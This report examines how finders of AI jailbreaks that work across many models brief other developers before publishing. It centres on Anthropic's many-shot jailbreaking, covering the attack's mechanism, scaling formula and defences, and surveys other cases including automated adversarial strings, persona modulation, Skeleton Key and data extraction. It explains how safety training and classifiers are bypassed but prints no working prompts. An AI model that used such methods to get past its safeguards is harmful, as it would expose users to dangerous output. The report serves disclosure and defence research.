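# Briefing other AI developers before publishing attacks that affect many models

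## What does it mean to brief other developers before publishing an attack?

In a briefing, the person or organisation that discovered an attack on AI models privately warns other affected developers before publishing it. These warnings are useful because some attacks work on several companies' models, so a paper about one model can serve as instructions for attacking the others. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described such an attack in a 2024 post, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, after briefing other developers about it.

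The practice borrows from software security, where people who find a flaw often tell those who can repair it before they tell the public. How well this approach works for AI models depends on what stops a model from answering a dangerous question, and on who can change the model once people are using it.

### How a model refuses, and how a jailbreak gets past it

After its initial training, a language model has broad abilities but hasn't yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, describes how its member companies add this safety training. They train the model to imitate examples of refusals to dangerous requests. They also collect judgements, from people or other AI systems, on which answers are better, and train the model towards the preferred kind. Safety training changes how the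 model behaves but leaves its underlying capabilities in place, so a model that declines a direct question may still answer when the question is reworded, split into steps or put in another context.

Developers therefore add further safeguards around the model. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that screens a model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. A classifier trained for the job can check an answer while the model is still producing it and cut it off midway. Monitoring is slower. Companies log use and search the logs for patterns that the classifiers missed, and staff read some of the conversations that automated systems flag. Depending on how serious the case looks, a company may block one answer, end the session or, in extreme cases, go to the police.

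Developers stack safeguards so that anyone who wants a forbidden answer has to get past every layer, but people still do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rate of prompt injections (inputs written to get round a model's safeguards) at about half when the attacker has ten tries. That figure comes from developers' own tests of models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rate was falling over that period, so the figure is a poor guide to the newest models.

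A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives output its safeguards should block. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses weapon-building instructions as an example of such output. Some jailbreaks work on a single topic, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker. Separately, an attack transfers if it was found on one model and also works on another. Transfer is the reason to brief other developers. A universal jailbreak that works only on Claude is a matter for Anthropic and the companies that run Claude for customers, but if a much narrower one also works on four other companies' models, those companies have a reason to want a briefing.

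A developer can address a jailbreak by training the model against the attack or training a classifier to detect it, which is seldom as simple as correcting a line of code. The Frontier Model Forum warns that overcorrecting makes a model refuse legitimate medical questions, and new variants of the attack may still get through. Developers need time to build a fix and check that it hasn't made the product worse, and there is no reason to expect two companies to need the same amount.

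### Who can change a model after release

A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer's or a partner's servers. When the developer changes it, the change applies to all users at once, whether or not they notice or agree.

Warning only a model's developer may leave some users unprotected, because people can also reach the model through a host, a company that runs someone else's model for customers, as cloud providers do. A new classifier on the developer's own website may do nothing for those customers. A host may also have its own safeguards. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, for example, Microsoft employees review content that automated systems have flagged. In *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common system of reporting flaws in AI, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that people use Claude in several versions and modes, through Anthropic's website, through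 its programming interface and inside other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told the researchers that to fix a problem they need to know the version and the route as well as the model's name, but most reporting forms collect only the name.

The difficulty is much greater with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run it on their own machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call such releases one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but can't close it again. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it protects only those who switch to it. A user who wants the harmful output has no reason to switch, and can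 also run the model without any classifier around it or retrain it until it stops refusing.

Companies that host open-weight models can replace their copies or put a classifier in front of them, so "unpatchable" is true only of the copies that people have downloaded. Someone who finds an attack on an open-weight model may still know of a dozen firms that could defend against it.

### The software practice behind the idea

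Coordinated disclosure is the security practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, on an agreed schedule. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has long handled such cases, describes it as a process for reducing the attacker's advantage while a repair is under way. The finder discovers the flaw, the vendor makes or maintains the faulty product, and deployers install the repair. A third-party coordinator may carry messages between them, check the report and help with the timing. One organisation can hold several of these roles. A cloud provider is often both vendor and deployer, as is the developer of a closed model.

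The process runs from discovery through reporting, checking, repair and publication to installation of the fix. An embargo is an agreement among those who know about the flaw to keep it secret until a set publication date. The fix window is the time between the first private warning and publication. CERT/CC observes that leaks become more likely as the number of parties and the length of the embargo grow, and that flaws involving more parties tend to take longer to fix. Large cases therefore tend to need longer embargoes and are more likely to leak.

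Most rules for this process assume one researcher and one company. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, a forum of security response teams, covers flaws that affect many vendors' products. Sometimes the products share a component, such as a code library that hundreds of them include. In other cases, vendors building competing versions of the same technology have all made the same mistake. FIRST's example is a weakness in the system that translates website names into network addresses. One program added a defence in 1999, and people stressed its importance on public mailing lists, but many rival programs lacked it until 2008, when somebody demonstrated a practical attack.

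FIRST lists several reasons why vendors fail to tell their peers about a shared problem. A vendor may not know who else has the problem, may not recognise it as a security flaw, or may keep quiet for commercial advantage. Publishing a fix is also risky, since an attacker can study it and work out that a competitor's product has the same flaw.

A jailbreak that transfers between models looks more like the name-system case than like a faulty library. Each company has built its own model and must find its own fix, because there is no shared component that one of them could repair for all. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also starts from the observation that AI failures may carry over between models and that several parties can have a part in dealing with them. It recommends coordination centres that would pass reports to whoever has signed up for news of a given model or kind of harm.

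Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that makes advance notice a general practice only for security vulnerabilities. To qualify, a problem must be reproducible, be widely agreed to be undesirable, give malicious actors meaningful help towards near-term harm, and have a specific and feasible fix. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks among these problems. It handles flattery, manipulation and most other failures of behaviour case by case, partly because public knowledge of them can help people choose safer products. A jailbreak of an open-weight model may meet every condition except having a feasible fix.

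### What sets a briefing apart

A briefing is most similar to a report to a single vendor. A researcher who breaks one company's model fills in that company's form, and the exchange may stay between the two. FIRST recognises this as a way that multi-vendor cases can go wrong, because the other vendors never hear about the problem. Longpre and colleagues find the same gap in AI, where recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a finder whose attack works on many systems has to notify each developer separately. Eight of the 12 reporting systems they compared do some coordination with other organisations, but the forms that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run accept reports only about the company's own systems. A briefing needs somebody to take responsibility for informing all the affected companies.

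The developer giving the briefing may well be a competitor of those receiving it. In ordinary software disclosure, the person who finds a flaw is often an outsider with nothing to sell to the vendor's customers. An AI laboratory that finds a jailbreak in its own model and then tries it on other developers' models is warning its rivals, and it already has a head start on the repair.

Briefing other developers also differs from sharing information through a standing group. In March 2025 the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability. Such a group has a fixed membership and no end date, and a firm can share a finding there without planning to publish it. A briefing concerns one attack, goes to whoever that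 attack affects, and is given ahead of a planned publication. The group can be a convenient way to deliver a briefing, but a developer outside it would still need a separate message.

A public post skips the private stage. When the finder publishes the details without waiting for a fix, security people call it full disclosure. Finders who do this usually argue that attackers may already know about the flaw and that users deserve to hear about it. In an internet survey of about 400 researchers cited by FIRST, 4% followed this course and 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure. The norm of coordinated disclosure seems weaker in AI. Longpre and colleagues say that many jailbreaks appear on social media, partly because even experienced researchers struggle to find reporting channels. As a middle course, the finder or vendor can announce that a flaw exists and when details will follow,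 without hinting at how to exploit it. The OpenSSL project, which maintains widely used encryption software, did this in April 2016 and gave its users five days to prepare for a set of serious fixes.

### One attack, four models

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the finder's difficulties, the finder has a universal jailbreak that works on four models from four developers. Models A, B and C are closed, and their developers need 2, 6 and 12 weeks respectively to build and test a fix. Model D is open-weight, so its developer can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

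CERT/CC reduces coordinated disclosure to recurring questions, one of which is "Who else needs to know what, and when?" For this finder, the developers of A, B and C are obvious recipients. If a cloud company hosts B, the finder may need to tell it directly or may leave that to B's developer. D's developer cannot repair the released copies but could strengthen the next version, and hosts of D could screen what their customers send. The question also covers models the finder has not tested. Transluce says that it may tell other developers when it reasonably believes that a flaw transfers, which is a lower bar than having shown that it does. Each additional recipient might help defend a model but might also leak the attack.

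The finder must also choose how much to include in the warning. It could say only that a certain kind of attack exists, describe the method, or hand over working examples. A developer given too little detail will struggle to reproduce the problem, but one given everything could use the attack against three competitors' products. Transluce sometimes withholds some of its attack prompts for a different reason, so that it can test whether a fix stops the attack in general or only the examples in the report. The finder must also decide how closely the public paper will follow the private warning.

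Deciding when to publish is harder. If the finder publishes after 2 weeks, the attack will keep working against B for another 4 weeks and against C for another 10, while anyone can read about it. If the finder waits 6 weeks, C will be the only closed model still vulnerable, for another 6 weeks. Waiting 12 weeks gives all three time to fix their models, but it also keeps B's and C's customers unaware of a jailbreak that somebody else may have found. The finder has only C's word that it needs 12 weeks. Published limits on how long a finder should wait vary, from Transluce's 60 days to the 90 days that PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses* reports as common in software. Twelve weeks, or 84 days, falls between them.

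No date is right for D in that sense, because waiting will never make the downloaded copies safe. They are as vulnerable in week 12 as in week 2, and for D a delay only changes how long attackers who have not found the method themselves go without it. The finder also may not be able to keep to the chosen date. According to CERT/CC, signs that someone is already using the attack are usually a strong reason to publish sooner, and they could appear in week 3, when A has finished its fix but B and C are still working on theirs.

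## What happened with many-shot jailbreaking in 2024?

In early 2024 Anthropic faced most of the same choices as the hypothetical finder above. Its researchers and their academic collaborators had an attack that worked on models from four companies, but no complete fix for it. On 2 April 2024 Anthropic published the attack with a full technical paper and announced that it had already briefed other AI developers. Very little is public about that briefing, although a great deal is public about the attack.

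### Why long prompts made the attack possible

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). At the start of 2023, a typical window was about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some were 1,000,000 tokens, the length of several long novels.

Language models pick up patterns from the text in their context window. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next English word without being told to. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. Many-shot jailbreaking uses it to override safety training. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges, or "shots", in which an assistant answers questions it should refuse, then puts the real question at the end. Other researchers had already studied versions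 with only a few shots, which safety training could generally withstand, but longer context windows made room for hundreds. Anthropic found that the attack failed on Claude 2.0 with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256.

The relation between the number of examples and success is regular enough to write as a formula. The researchers measured the probability P that a model gave to a harmful answer after n examples, and found that on average

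−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

The left-hand side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely and falls towards zero as the answer becomes certain. C reflects how resistant the model is at the start, and α how quickly further examples reduce that resistance. K is a floor that the curve approaches as the attacker adds examples. Curves of this shape are called power laws.

With invented values of C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the harmful answer has a probability of about 0.03% after one example, 14% after 16 and 61% after 256. A developer who tested such a model with only a few examples would have seen almost no harmful answers.

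Anthropic found similar curves for harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions, which suggests that the attack relies on the same in-context learning that makes the models useful. If so, the weakness may be hard to remove without damaging that ability. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples and so tended to need fewer of them.

### Which models the paper tested

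The paper compared five models from four developers: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough to make all five adopt the unwanted behaviour.

The unwanted behaviour in that comparison was fairly mild. The models answered yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy. The tests with requests about topics such as weapons and disinformation used only Claude 2.0. The paper therefore gives good evidence that the weakness transferred, but much weaker evidence that a user could have extracted dangerous instructions from all five models.

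The researchers left out Google DeepMind's models because Google did not provide the probability readings the comparison needed. The OECD's *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, still lists those models as affected. They may well have been affected, since Google was among the companies offering very long context windows, but the paper reported no results for them.

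Fewer people could use the attack in its standard form because it required access to a model's programming interface. Consumer sites such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented conversation history. However, Anthropic found that the attack could work with shorter prompts when combined with other jailbreaks. It also worked when the examples and the final question were on different topics, and the researchers thought a long enough version might be a universal jailbreak.

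### What Anthropic tried as a defence

Shortening the context window would have stopped the attack entirely, but Anthropic preferred to look for a fix that let users keep the benefit of longer inputs.

Anthropic's researchers then tested whether more of the usual safety training would help, and also trained models to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts of up to ten examples. Both approaches raised C and left α almost unchanged, so the attack needed more examples but still worked with enough of them. In the invented case above, doubling C to 16 cuts the probability after 256 examples from 61% to 37%, but an attacker who supplies 1,024 examples raises it back to 61%. Anthropic said that raising C might be enough for a model with a limited context window, but an attacker could lower C again by adding a second jailbreak.

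The researchers had more success changing the prompt before it reached the model. They tested two such changes against a 205-example attack that sought deceptive content from Claude 2.0. Putting examples of refusals at the front of the prompt reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Adding a written warning before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%.

The 2% figure that news reports repeated comes from one category of request on one model. The researchers left it to future work to measure how much the warning would degrade answers to ordinary users. Attackers could also change the layout of the invented conversation, which altered C but hardly affected α, so a filter trained to spot the usual layout could miss other versions. At publication Anthropic had "some mitigations" in place and was working on others. It described the approach as classifying and modifying prompts but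 did not specify which measures were live on its products.

### What later work found about defences

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published in July 2024, Meta cited Anthropic's paper and reported that fine-tuning had neutralised the attack even when the prompt contained 256 examples. Later outside tests of the smallest Llama 3.1 model don't fit that claim well.

Ackerman ran one of these tests with Nina Panickssery, a co-author of the 2024 paper. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), they attacked Meta's released Llama 3.1 8B with 48 examples. Two AI models acting as judges rated only about 55% of its answers appropriate on one set of harmful questions, and 3–4% on a set meant to provoke insults. After they trained the model on about 4,000 examples, many of which showed it recovering from such an attack, the figures rose to 98% and at least 97%. The trained model also refused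 fewer harmless requests.

Ackerman and Panickssery's training flattened the curve, often completely, which contradicts the 2024 finding that training leaves its slope, α, unchanged. They think the difference came from including attacks with disguised formatting in the training data. A flat curve would mean a real fix, while a higher starting point only means that attackers need longer prompts. Their experiment can't settle the disagreement because they used one small model and kept their prompts within 8,192 tokens, far shorter than those that made the attack a worry. On the one test set where the curve still sloped, they projected that about 256 examples would break the trained model again, though they tested no more than 48.

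Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, noted Meta's reported improvement but concluded that current defences may not be adequate for long contexts. They found that long prompts could succeed even when the examples in them were not malicious, so a filter that looks for harmful examples could miss them. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let two reasoning models spend more computation before answering. This improved robustness across a variety of attacks, and in many cases the success rate tended towards zero, with important exceptions. The researchers did not train the models against these attacks, so if the result holds up, developers could use this defence without being briefed on an attack in advance.

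The most detailed recent tests are in a May 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. They tracked how two small models internally represented the final question as the number of harmful examples grew. The representation drifted step by step from the region associated with refusal towards the region associated with harmless requests. The researchers interpret this as temporary fine-tuning, as if each example trained the model slightly for the length of one conversation. Their defence adds one fixed example of a refusal after the user's question to push the representation back. The table gives the success rates they reported for a many-shot attack on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

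| Model | No defence | One refusal example added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (open-weight) | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The position of the refusal in the prompt makes a large difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 58% of the time with the refusal at the start and 42.5% of the time with it in the middle. This may help explain Anthropic's 2024 results, in which warnings on both sides of the prompt reduced the attack's success much more than refusals at the front.

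The figures for undefended models are approximate. Chen and colleagues give 63.5% as Llama's rate with 32 examples in one place and as its rate with 64 in another. They tested the defence against four existing attacks, none designed to defeat it, and an attacker who knew about the added refusal might find a way round it. Like a classifier, the defence does not protect copies of Llama that attackers have downloaded.

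Many-shot prompts also remained useful in other attacks. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which describes an attack from late 2024, reports that adding many-shot examples let the attack reach the same success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28 times faster. Anthropic released that model after publishing the many-shot paper.

### What is on record about the briefing

Anthropic's public account of the briefing consists of two statements in its April 2024 post. It wrote, "We briefed other AI developers about this vulnerability in advance", and said it had confidentially shared the details with "many of our fellow researchers both in academia and at competing AI companies".

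Nothing else about the briefing appears to be public. Anthropic did not name the recipients or say how many there were. It gave no date for the first warning, so outsiders can't tell how long recipients had to fix the problem before publication. It did not say whether "the details" meant a description, a draft of the paper or working prompts, or whether they included the results on defences. It also did not say whether the recipients agreed to an embargo or had any influence over the publication date. No recipient seems to have confirmed the briefing publicly or described a change it made in response. The Decoder's *Anthropic study reveals how malicious examples can bypass LLM safety measures*, a news report on the research, repeated Anthropic's account without naming any recipients.

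The paper's collaborators had tested models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, so Anthropic knew that all three companies were affected and ought to be told. The conference version cites OpenAI documentation that the team consulted on 28 January 2024, about nine weeks before publication. The team was probably working on OpenAI's models by then, but the citation doesn't show when any warning to OpenAI was sent. It is unknown whether Anthropic also told the models' hosts.

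Later test results don't show whether the briefing had any effect. Anthropic had found that larger models tended to be more vulnerable, so the low rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the table suggest that their developers did something about the problem. But both models came out after April 2024, by which time the paper was public. Chen and colleagues also tested DeepSeek's V3 model, which had a similar rate of 12.1% with 256 examples. To measure the briefing's effect, someone would have had to attack the models of briefed and unbriefed companies just before publication, and nobody appears to have reported such a test.

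### Why Anthropic published, and the case against

The obvious objection to publishing is that people who wanted to misuse the paper could read it. The researchers included samples of the material they had used and accepted that malicious actors could easily adopt the method, but they judged that the benefits of disclosure "currently" outweighed the risk. Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing, some more convincing than others.

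The most persuasive reason for publishing is that somebody else would soon have found the attack, if they hadn't already. Two research groups had described short versions in 2023, and the conference version of Anthropic's paper also cites two groups that were by then scaling up harmless in-context learning to many examples. Combining the two ideas was a small step. Withholding the method would not have hidden much either, since a one-sentence description of the attack gives most of it away. But the paper also showed how many examples the attack needed and which defences failed. Attackers would otherwise have had to work that out, though defenders needed the information too.

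Anthropic also argued that publication would speed up a fix. Meta's fine-tuning within four months supports this, as do the later papers on defences, all of which built on published work. Publication also helped attackers somewhat. In tests by Chen and colleagues, PANDAS, a later attack that extends many-shot jailbreaking, succeeded 68% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 63.5% for the original. Against GPT-4o the gain was negligible, at 10.5% compared with 10.2%. By then a much stronger attack on that model existed, an unrelated one that unfolds over several turns of conversation and succeeded 89.3% of the time.

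Those figures don't cover the weeks just after publication, when the risk was probably greatest. About 128 examples had been enough to jailbreak all five models in the original comparison, and Anthropic had not finished its own defences. The OECD entry classes the case as a hazard and reports no actual harm. That is weak evidence that none occurred, because outsiders seldom learn what someone did with a jailbroken model.

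A longer embargo might have reduced that risk by giving other companies time to add filters and warnings. But it would have had no natural end point, because Anthropic thought it possible that nobody could fully fix this flaw. Anthropic hasn't said when it first warned the other companies, so it's unclear whether they had enough time before 2 April.

Anthropic's hope of encouraging a culture in which companies share exploits supports briefing more than publishing, because its competitors could have learned about the attack in confidence, as many apparently did. Publication did reach developers and hosts that Anthropic had not briefed, whether by oversight or by choice.

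Anthropic's remaining reason for publishing was that the models of 2024 did not yet pose "truly catastrophic risks", so it was better to find and fix such problems before more capable models arrived. It added that few people were yet using models in high-stakes settings such as defence and healthcare, but it expected this to change quickly. This argument weakens as models improve. Someone who found an equally simple attack on a model that could give substantial help with a weapon would have to justify publishing it on other grounds.

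## Which other attacks were shown to developers first, and what was held back?

Some researchers warned AI developers about attacks before publishing them even before Anthropic did so with many-shot jailbreaking, and others have done so since. Almost all the evidence about these briefings comes from the researchers who found the attacks, usually in a few sentences of the paper describing the attack. Two of the attacks extracted training data or parts of a model, so they were not jailbreaks, but their finders had to make the same decisions about whom to warn and what to publish.

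### Two jailbreaks from 2023

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a program could find jailbreaks automatically. The program searched for strings of odd-looking text that, when added to a request, made a model more likely to comply. The researchers developed the strings on small open-weight models and found that many also worked on closed ones. At its best, the attack succeeded on 87% of test requests to GPT-3.5, 66% to Google's PaLM 2 and nearly 50% to GPT-4, but on only 2.1% to Claude 2.

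According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had not planned to attack closed models, but one member decided to try ChatGPT while they were discussing their results on Meta's chatbot. Before publishing, they shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Their statement doesn't say how long before, or whether they also warned the developers of the other open-weight models that the attack broke, such as Falcon and Pythia. They released their code, but the main text of the paper leaves out complete attack strings and the most dangerous parts of the models' answers.

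Zou and colleagues had warned the companies, so they expected the examples in the paper to "likely cease to function". At least one still worked when the paper came out. On 27 July 2023, the software developer Simon Willison tried a published string on ChatGPT and got the result the researchers described, as he reports in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. That was one attempt on one company's model. Blocking the string would have achieved little, since the researchers' program can produce more.

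The wider weakness lasted much longer. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reported that a later universal attack transferred to OpenAI's GPT-4o 76% of the time and to o3-mini 66% of the time. OpenAI released both models well after it received the 2023 warning, though newer models have since replaced them.

The other jailbreak, persona modulation, gets a model to play a character who would agree to a harmful request. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the attack prompts. These raised the share of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.5% on GPT-4, and the same prompts produced harmful answers 61% of the time on Claude 2 and 36% on Vicuna, an open-weight model. The AI classifier that scored the answers missed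 about a third of the harmful ones in a sample that people had checked, so the true rates were probably higher.

Shah and colleagues told the organisations responsible for the three models about the attack before publishing, so that they could act in advance. They deliberately described the method in general terms, left out the specific prompts and blacked out details in a sample answer about making drugs. They did not give dates for this contact or say whether any of the organisations replied.

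### Training data and stolen parameters

Language models memorise some of their training text, which can include private information. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make ChatGPT abandon its usual chat style and print memorised text. The method recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200 in fees.

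"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" is the only paper in the group with a full set of dates. The team discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI 50 days later, on 30 August, and gave it 90 days before publication, ending on 28 November. Several independent researchers had come across the same exploit in early August, before OpenAI was told, but they didn't realise that the strange output was training data.

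Seven of the ten researchers listed an affiliation with Google DeepMind, so this was largely one major developer's staff warning another. The attack did not work on any other company's production model that they tested. They still shared their findings with the developers of the open models in the study, including Llama, Falcon and Mistral, because older techniques could extract data from those models. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) later reported similar behaviour in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not in OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

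*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack to recover a model's parameters. The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token that could come next. Because there are far more scores than internal numbers, the scores follow a mathematical pattern. The researchers could use this pattern to work out the length of the list and, for some models, the layer itself. Recovering the whole layer cost less than $20 for each of two small OpenAI models, and they estimated it would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

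The attack needed a programming interface that gave users detailed scores or let them adjust the scores. OpenAI and Google both offered one. Carlini and colleagues told every service they knew was vulnerable, and several popular services that were not, in case a variant worked there. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting layers of its models, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data.

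OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. No other case here has a documented response from the companies that received the warning. A response was more likely in this case because the companies could fix the problem by restricting what the interface offered, without retraining a model, and because employees of both had co-written the paper.

### Skeleton Key

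Microsoft, which develops its own models and hosts other companies' models, found a jailbreak called Skeleton Key. It persuades a model to relax its rules and answer requests it would normally refuse. ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs* lists seven models on which it worked in tests during April and May 2024, from six developers: Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. According to SecurityWeek, only GPT-4 had some protection against it, which covered attempts made through the ordinary user message.

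Microsoft told the other affected vendors about Skeleton Key before it published the details, according to Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (June 2024). Microsoft's blog post announcing the attack mentions that a talk at the company's Build conference had already covered it briefly under the name Master Key. It is unclear whether the vendors were warned before that talk. Microsoft also set up filters for the models it manages on Azure, its cloud service.

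Microsoft held back less than Shah and colleagues had. It published a worked example, which Redmondmag's *Microsoft Skeleton Key Attacks* (2024) described in enough detail for readers to follow. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft played down the danger, saying that a jailbreak narrows the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do, but doesn't expose other users' data or give an attacker control of the system.

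### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Few recent cases are documented. The clearest is from May 2026, when *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) described a jailbreak of image generators that works by rewording requests. The paper reported success rates of 83% on Google's Nano Banana Pro, 67% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 100% on the open-weight Stable Diffusion XL. These figures need some caution, since another comparison in the paper gives 66% for Stable Diffusion XL.

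Mukhopadhyay notified the safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI before submitting the paper, but none had confirmed a fix when he wrote it. He published his code and all the jailbreak prompts but only a selection of the images, and offers the rest to vetted researchers who sign an agreement. His ethics statement says the paper describes the reworded prompts only at a high level, but an appendix prints several of them in full.

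0DIN, a network founded by Mozilla that collects security flaws in AI systems, tested a jailbreak on models from Cohere, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to CyberSecTools' directory entry *0DIN Multi-Model Guardrail Jailbreak "Correct Me"*. Anyone can read a summary, but only subscribers to 0DIN's threat feed get the full prompts and the signatures for detecting them. The entry rates the flaw's severity as low and its social impact as a significant risk. It gives no sign of whether or when the four developers received a private warning.

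In January 2026 an independent researcher posted *Copies of reporting attempts of actively exploitable universal zero-day level exploits* (2026), a record of reports to Google, Anthropic, xAI and several US agencies about flaws said to affect every production language model. The posting documents attempts to warn them but isn't independent evidence that the flaws exist.

Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) reports that the anonymous researcher known as Pliny the Liberator has jailbroken ChatGPT, Grok and Claude for years and has done some work with OpenAI on its safeguards. It also describes an online community of more than 20,000 people who develop new methods together. Citing *Time* magazine, it says he began publishing his techniques after several companies ignored his private warnings. In June 2026 he announced on X that he had got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 within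 two days of its release, and he listed the kinds of technique he had combined.

In July, by contrast, he said that he was withholding a jailbreak that worked on all the leading models. There appears to be no outside test of this claim and no public record that he has shared the method with developers or published it since. His history is a reason not to dismiss the claim, but the claim goes well beyond the best measured results. Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded on most requests to one company's model but almost none to another's.

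### The disclosures side by side

In the table, "not stated" means that the finder's disclosure statement, or the coverage of it, does not give the information.

| Finder and attack | Models affected | Told before publication | Lead time | What recipients changed | What the finder withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, automatically found strings (2023) | ChatGPT, Bard, Claude, Llama 2 and other open-weight models | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Full strings in the main text and some harmful output; code released |
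| Shah and colleagues, persona modulation (2023) | GPT-4, Claude 2, Vicuna | Organisations responsible for the three models | Not stated | Not stated | Specific prompts and some harmful output |
| Nasr and colleagues, training data extraction (2023) | ChatGPT; older techniques worked on open models | OpenAI; developers of the open models | 90 days for OpenAI; others not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
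| Carlini and colleagues, parameter theft (2024) | OpenAI and Google models | All services known to be vulnerable, and several others | Not stated | OpenAI and Google altered their interfaces | Not stated; data from OpenAI's models deleted |
| Microsoft, Skeleton Key (2024) | Seven models from six developers | Other affected vendors | Not stated | Not stated; Microsoft added filters on Azure | Not stated; worked example published |
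| 0DIN, "Correct Me" (date not stated) | Models from Cohere, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Full prompts, except for subscribers |
| Mukhopadhyay, reworded image requests (2026) | Nano Banana Pro, GPT-Image-2, Stable Diffusion XL | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Stability AI | Not stated | No confirmed fix | Most of the images; code and prompts released |
| Pliny, unnamed jailbreak (July 2026) | All leading models, by his own account | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The whole method |

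### How much detail to publish

The finders are vague about how much detail they gave developers. Zou and colleagues mention "preliminary results", Microsoft mentions its findings, and Shah and colleagues write only that they informed the organisations. The finders differ much more clearly in what they told the public.

Zou and colleagues argue for publishing everything. Their techniques were easy to implement, similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and they thought any dedicated team would eventually have found the attack. Hand-written jailbreaks were also already widespread, so they thought one more method added little harm "for the time being". They expected the risk to grow as people gave models more freedom to act.

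Their own results weaken part of this argument. Their search method succeeded 88% of the time on a test where a very similar earlier method succeeded 25% of the time, and they credited the improvement to carefully combining known techniques. The code therefore gave readers the part that earlier teams had failed to get right. A dedicated team might well have worked it out independently, but less skilled people would probably have had to wait for someone else to release it.

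Full publication also lets outsiders check a claim, as Willison did immediately. Mukhopadhyay similarly argues for releasing prompts because developers can use them to test a model and train it to refuse. He preferred a quick, reproducible account of three models to a broader study six months later. That is a reasonable argument for speed, but it doesn't explain why he had to release the prompts to everybody when he was willing to restrict the images.

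Publishing only a general description, as Shah and colleagues did, is meant to warn people about a weakness without giving them a working attack. How much protection this gives depends on how hard the attack is to rebuild from the description. Shah and colleagues estimated that writing a persona attack by hand takes one to four hours, so withholding the prompts may have delayed a capable reader who understood the idea by only a few hours, though it would have delayed a novice longer. For Skeleton Key and many-shot jailbreaking, the general description is most of the attack. Zou and colleagues' search program is the clearest case where leaving the code out of a paper would have withheld something substantial.

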